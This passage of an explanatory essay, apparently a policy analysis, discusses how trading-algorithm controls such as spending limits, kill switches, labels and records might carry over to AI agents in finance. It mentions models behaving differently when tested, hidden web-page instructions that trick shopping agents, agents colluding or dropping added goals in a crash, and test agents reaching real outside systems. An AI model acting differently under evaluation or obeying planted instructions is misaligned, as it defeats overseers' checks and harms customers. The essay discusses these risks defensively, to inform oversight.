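British policy is moving beyond the existing rules. In June the Treasury was preparing to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, as PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

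### When many agents decide alike

Even agents that each work as intended can cause trouble together. In 2023, Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, predicted that people would one day trace a financial crisis to a single model or data supplier that too many institutions had relied on (Frazier, 2024, *Selling Spirals*).

Suppose ten funds each have a 30% chance of selling after bad news. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell is about six in a million. If they all use the same model that always gives them the same answer, the chance is 30%. On average three funds sell in both cases, so a supervisor who checked one fund at a time would see no difference.

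The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Gensler that the number of models would grow and trading would become more diverse. In the example, if the ten funds were spread evenly over five independent models, the chance of all ten selling would fall to about 0.24%. Diversity helps a great deal, but only if the models reach different decisions. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, was worried about traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026).

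In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned about "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems that traders might not fully understand. He said that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These statements are compatible, because he was describing what agents could do if they became common. That month, the Financial Policy Committee still considered their use in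 the most important financial functions limited.

Central banks are now trying to replace such warnings with evidence. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Its *Project Logos* (2026) describes the design. Some of the simulated asset managers follow written rules and others are large language models. The researchers will put both kinds in the same controlled conditions and compare how they interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time.

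The comparison matters because funds with written rules can herd too. If both kinds of manager sell together after a shock, the cause may be the shock or the constraints on the funds. If only the language models do, the models are a more likely cause. The BIS also plans to examine whether stress amplifies the effect and whether interventions could change it. Breeden mentioned adding public policy goals to an agent's own objectives as one possible intervention. That would be harder to verify than an outside limit, since an agent might follow the added goal in calm markets and abandon it in a crash.

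The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, and the Bank was still working on it in November. The design concerns which investments managers choose, so it won't necessarily show how agents behave when they split an order into smaller ones, the step where the fund company's program went wrong in 2010.

Even a good simulation would not show supervisors what real agents are doing today. According to Frazier, Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, has proposed that large institutions send regulators encrypted reports of their activities. Regulators could then calculate how the market as a whole might move without learning any one firm's plans. Kurshan and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which software at the regulator monitors anonymised data from many firms. This monitoring would be one of four layers of oversight, alongside checks attached to each model, controls at each firm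 and independent audits. In their plan, some of the monitoring software would consist of AI agents. Regulators would need to make sure these agents did not share the weaknesses of the models they monitored.

### Eight controls and the conditions they need

Algorithmic trading is unusually easy to control because orders reach exchanges through a limited number of licensed firms, each order has a price and a quantity, and the exchange can halt trading. The table covers eight of the controls and whether each would still work without some of these features.

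| Control | What made it work in markets | Agent run by a licensed firm | Agent on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and named owner | The firm knows what it launched | Works, but owners may know little about bought models | Often nobody keeps a list |
| Identity labels | Exchanges can require them and trace them to a firm | Works on exchanges | Works where a bank or website checks the label |
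| Spending limits | Orders are numbers and pass through a gateway | Works for trades and payments | Works for payments, but not for most other actions |
| Staged launch | Small orders do little harm | Mostly works | May not reveal fraud |
| Separate test system | A program without market access can't trade | Works if the system has no live connections | Harder, since almost any internet link can have real effects |
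| Activity records | Regulated firms keep standard, time-stamped messages | Works if the firm also saves what the agent read | Several companies each hold a part |
| Kill switch | A gateway can cancel and refuse orders | Works | Each company can stop only part of the activity |
| Yearly self-assessment | The algorithm stays much the same between reviews | Weak if the model changes often | Usually nobody has to write one |

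### Inventories, owners and labels

A British bank can add AI agents to the inventory that the PRA already expects it to keep for trading algorithms. Counting agents will be as awkward as counting strategies. If a bank rents one model and 500 employees each write instructions for it, the bank could list one agent or 500. A better entry would describe a set of permissions, such as paying approved suppliers up to £5,000 a day. Permissions determine how much damage an agent can do, and the bank has to set them anyway.

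The named owner may not know much about the model. Third-party AI is present in 53% of the systems that British financial firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). 凤凰网 reported that only 24% of firms said they deeply understood these outside systems, and that 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about security. Legal responsibility for bought software doesn't give a firm access to the supplier's test results. An owner who can't explain the model can still say what it is allowed to do and how to stop it.

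The Financial Policy Committee wants institutions to be able to tell which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Labels on trading orders don't record that authority. Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a refundable flight on Friday for under £300, and it buys a non-refundable one on Saturday for £280. The payment record would show the agent, the customer and an acceptable price. The bank could see the mistake only if it also had the customer's instruction.

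A label also has to be hard to fake or leave out. In India, brokers can trace a retail algorithm's orders through a fixed internet address. On the open internet, an agent that logs in with a customer's password may look the same as the customer. Websites could ask operators to identify their agents, but dishonest operators would not. Payments are easier to control because they pass through a bank or payment company, which could refuse any without a valid label.

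If every purchase carried a label, someone could use the records to reconstruct a household's life. The central record could hold a code in place of the customer's name, as the American audit trail for shares does, so anyone who stole the data would learn much less.

### Limits outside the agent's control

Spending limits carry over best, because a bank can enforce them without knowing anything about the agent. The bank or payment company has to apply the limit, because the model may misapply an instruction to spend at most £150 a week. If the bank refuses payments that would take spending above £150, the agent cannot exceed the limit.

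Suppose an agent buys a week's groceries for £60, fails to record the order and keeps placing it again. The second order brings the bank's running total to £120. The bank refuses the third because it would bring the total to £180, which is over the customer's limit. The customer has paid £60 too much, but the repeated spending has stopped. The customer should not be able to raise the limit through the agent, just as traders should not be able to change their own hard blocks.

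Spending limits still don't prevent some expensive mistakes. One share of a company is the same as another, so a cap on price and size covers most of what can go wrong with a single order. Other purchases have terms that a cap doesn't cover. An agent could buy the wrong size of shoes from a shop that gives no refunds, or accept a £1 trial that renews at £40 a month. Almost any limit would allow the £1 payment. A bank could require the customer's approval for new subscriptions, but sending private documents to a stranger or deleting a file involves no payment. To prevent those actions, a firm has to restrict the tools and data the agent can use.

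A limit also has to cover all the routes an agent can use. An agent with a £150 limit on each of three cards can spend £450. After Knight's accident, American trading firms proposed a separate exposure limit at each exchange, which had the same problem. The customer's bank could apply a single limit if it had issued all three cards. Otherwise some other company would have to see payments from every card.

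Limits on how much each customer can transfer would not stop a bank run. Barr warned that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. Suppose 200,000 customers of one bank have agents that react to the same news by each moving £5,000 to another bank. The customers' original bank loses £1 billion in deposits, although every transfer is well under a limit of £10,000.

A limit on speed might help more. According to Frazier, the economist Albert Kyle has proposed exchanges where traders state how many shares they want to buy and the maximum speed for buying them. At 250 contracts a minute, the fund company's 75,000 contracts in May 2010 would have taken five hours to sell instead of about twenty minutes, and heavier trading by others would not have made the algorithm sell faster.

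A bank could limit how much money agents move out in an hour. But customers who knew about the limit would have a reason to withdraw before others reached it, much as investors may sell before a circuit breaker halts trading. The limit would also delay people who urgently needed their money. Regulators should probably treat it as an emergency measure and require banks to hold enough cash for faster outflows than in the past.

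### Launches and tests

A firm can launch an agent in stages, as trading firms often do with algorithms. The agent first makes recommendations, then acts with a person's approval, and finally acts alone under a low limit. The firm could use the levels in the British survey as stages, and decide from the evidence at each level whether the agent moves to the next.

Like Citigroup's trader, a customer who has to approve every item in a weekly shop would probably stop reading the approval requests. An agent would do better to ask only about unusual actions, such as buying from a new seller, starting a subscription or paying far more than the usual price.

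Small trials also reveal little about fraud. A share order can lose money in a trial for the same reasons as in full use, but criminals have little reason to attack an agent with £20 to spend. Once millions of agents can pay, hiding instructions for them on web pages becomes worthwhile. Kurshan and colleagues suggest giving agents less autonomy in hostile or customer-facing settings and more in controlled, low-risk ones. By that standard, an agent that shops on the open internet should have less freedom than one that sorts documents inside a bank. But companies that sell shopping agents have an incentive to give them more freedom, because customers want an agent that finishes the job.

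Tests before launch are less reliable for AI agents than for conventional algorithms because some models behave differently when tested. Breeden raised this in her speech and, according to 信報's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), compared models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and act differently when someone is watching. A trading program with fixed rules can recognise a test and change its behaviour only if somebody programs it to, but some AI models can do so without anyone planning it.

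Firms can reduce this problem by making tests resemble normal work and comparing the results with records of what the agent does after launch. If an agent asks for confirmation before 95% of large purchases in tests but only 60% in real use, more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Firms should also set limits on the assumption that the tests may have missed something, such as a spending cap at the bank, which works even if the agent behaved deceptively in tests.

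The opposite problem is a test that affects real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of cybersecurity tests in which its models had entered real outside systems because the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Trading firms can separate tests from live trading fairly easily, because a program can't trade without market access. An agent with a web browser can affect outsiders through almost any open connection. Firms should therefore block outside connections by default and give test agents accounts that contain no real money. They should also check the separation from outside the test system, because an agent that has been told its surroundings are simulated may still be connected to real systems.

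### Records and kill switches

Records of what agents do are as valuable as trading records, but more scattered. The company that supplies the agent may hold its instructions and intermediate steps, the shop has the order, and the bank has the payment record. After a mistake, an investigator would have to match all three sets of records, much as SEC staff had to combine records from exchanges and brokers in 2010. A shared transaction number, passed along with the label, would make this far easier.

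The agent's operator should also save what the agent read. A web page can change within minutes, so a page that tricked an agent into buying a fake product might be gone by the time the customer complains. A trading firm can use exchanges' data feeds to reconstruct the prices its algorithm saw, but no comparable archive covers every page on the internet. The agent's own explanation of the purchase can't replace this record, because a model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it.

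The model's supplier can cut off an agent's access to the model, the bank can refuse its payments, and the customer can withdraw permission. If the agent runs on a downloaded copy of the model, the supplier can't switch it off, but the bank can still block its payments. The bank should be able to do this without cooperation from the agent's maker.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems, just as stopping a trading algorithm can leave a firm with an unfinished hedge. If an agent has bought a non-refundable flight and the bank then blocks it from booking a hotel, the traveller may have nowhere to stay. A good kill switch would stop new purchases and tell the customer which ones the agent has already made. Refund rules would determine whether those payments can be reversed.

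The market-wide stop that Breeden raised would be simplest if it stopped everyone, as a circuit breaker does, because the exchange would not have to identify the AI agents. In payments that would be far too disruptive, because investors can usually wait fifteen minutes to sell shares, but a halt of that length to all card payments would leave people unable to pay in shops or at petrol stations. A stop that affected only agents would do less harm, but it would need reliable labels to identify them. If many firms used the same supplier's model, stopping that model could also remove a large share of the buyers from a falling market, as happened when market makers withdrew in 2010.

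### Yearly reviews and outside auditors

The yearly self-assessment is the requirement least suited to AI agents. It often changed little at trading firms, and AI models can change much more between reviews. Kurshan and colleagues call for real-time oversight because they consider periodic reviews insufficient. If a supplier updates a model every two months, a yearly report could describe a version the firm stopped using five updates ago. 凤凰网 also warned that a supplier's faulty update could cause trading systems at several institutions to miscalculate risk at the same time.

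A yearly review still suits things that change slowly, such as who may approve an agent and whether the kill switch works. The firm should retest the agent after each update to its model, instructions or tools. RTS 6 treats material changes similarly, but a firm that rents its model also needs a contract requiring the supplier to announce changes to it.

International guidance is broadly similar. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter reports that the 12 practices include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Trading firms already have duties in most of these areas, so the practices could help financial firms that have never had to follow rules like RTS 6. They do not by themselves cover agents that no financial firm operates.

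The United States is trying a similar approach with the companies that build the models. In December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January 2027. Auditors at the developers could check claims that banks and trading firms now mostly accept on a supplier's word. But the commitments are voluntary, and a certificate would be no more useful than Knight's if the auditors only confirmed that the listed controls existed. They would learn more by giving an agent a spending limit in a sealed test system and trying to make it exceed that limit.
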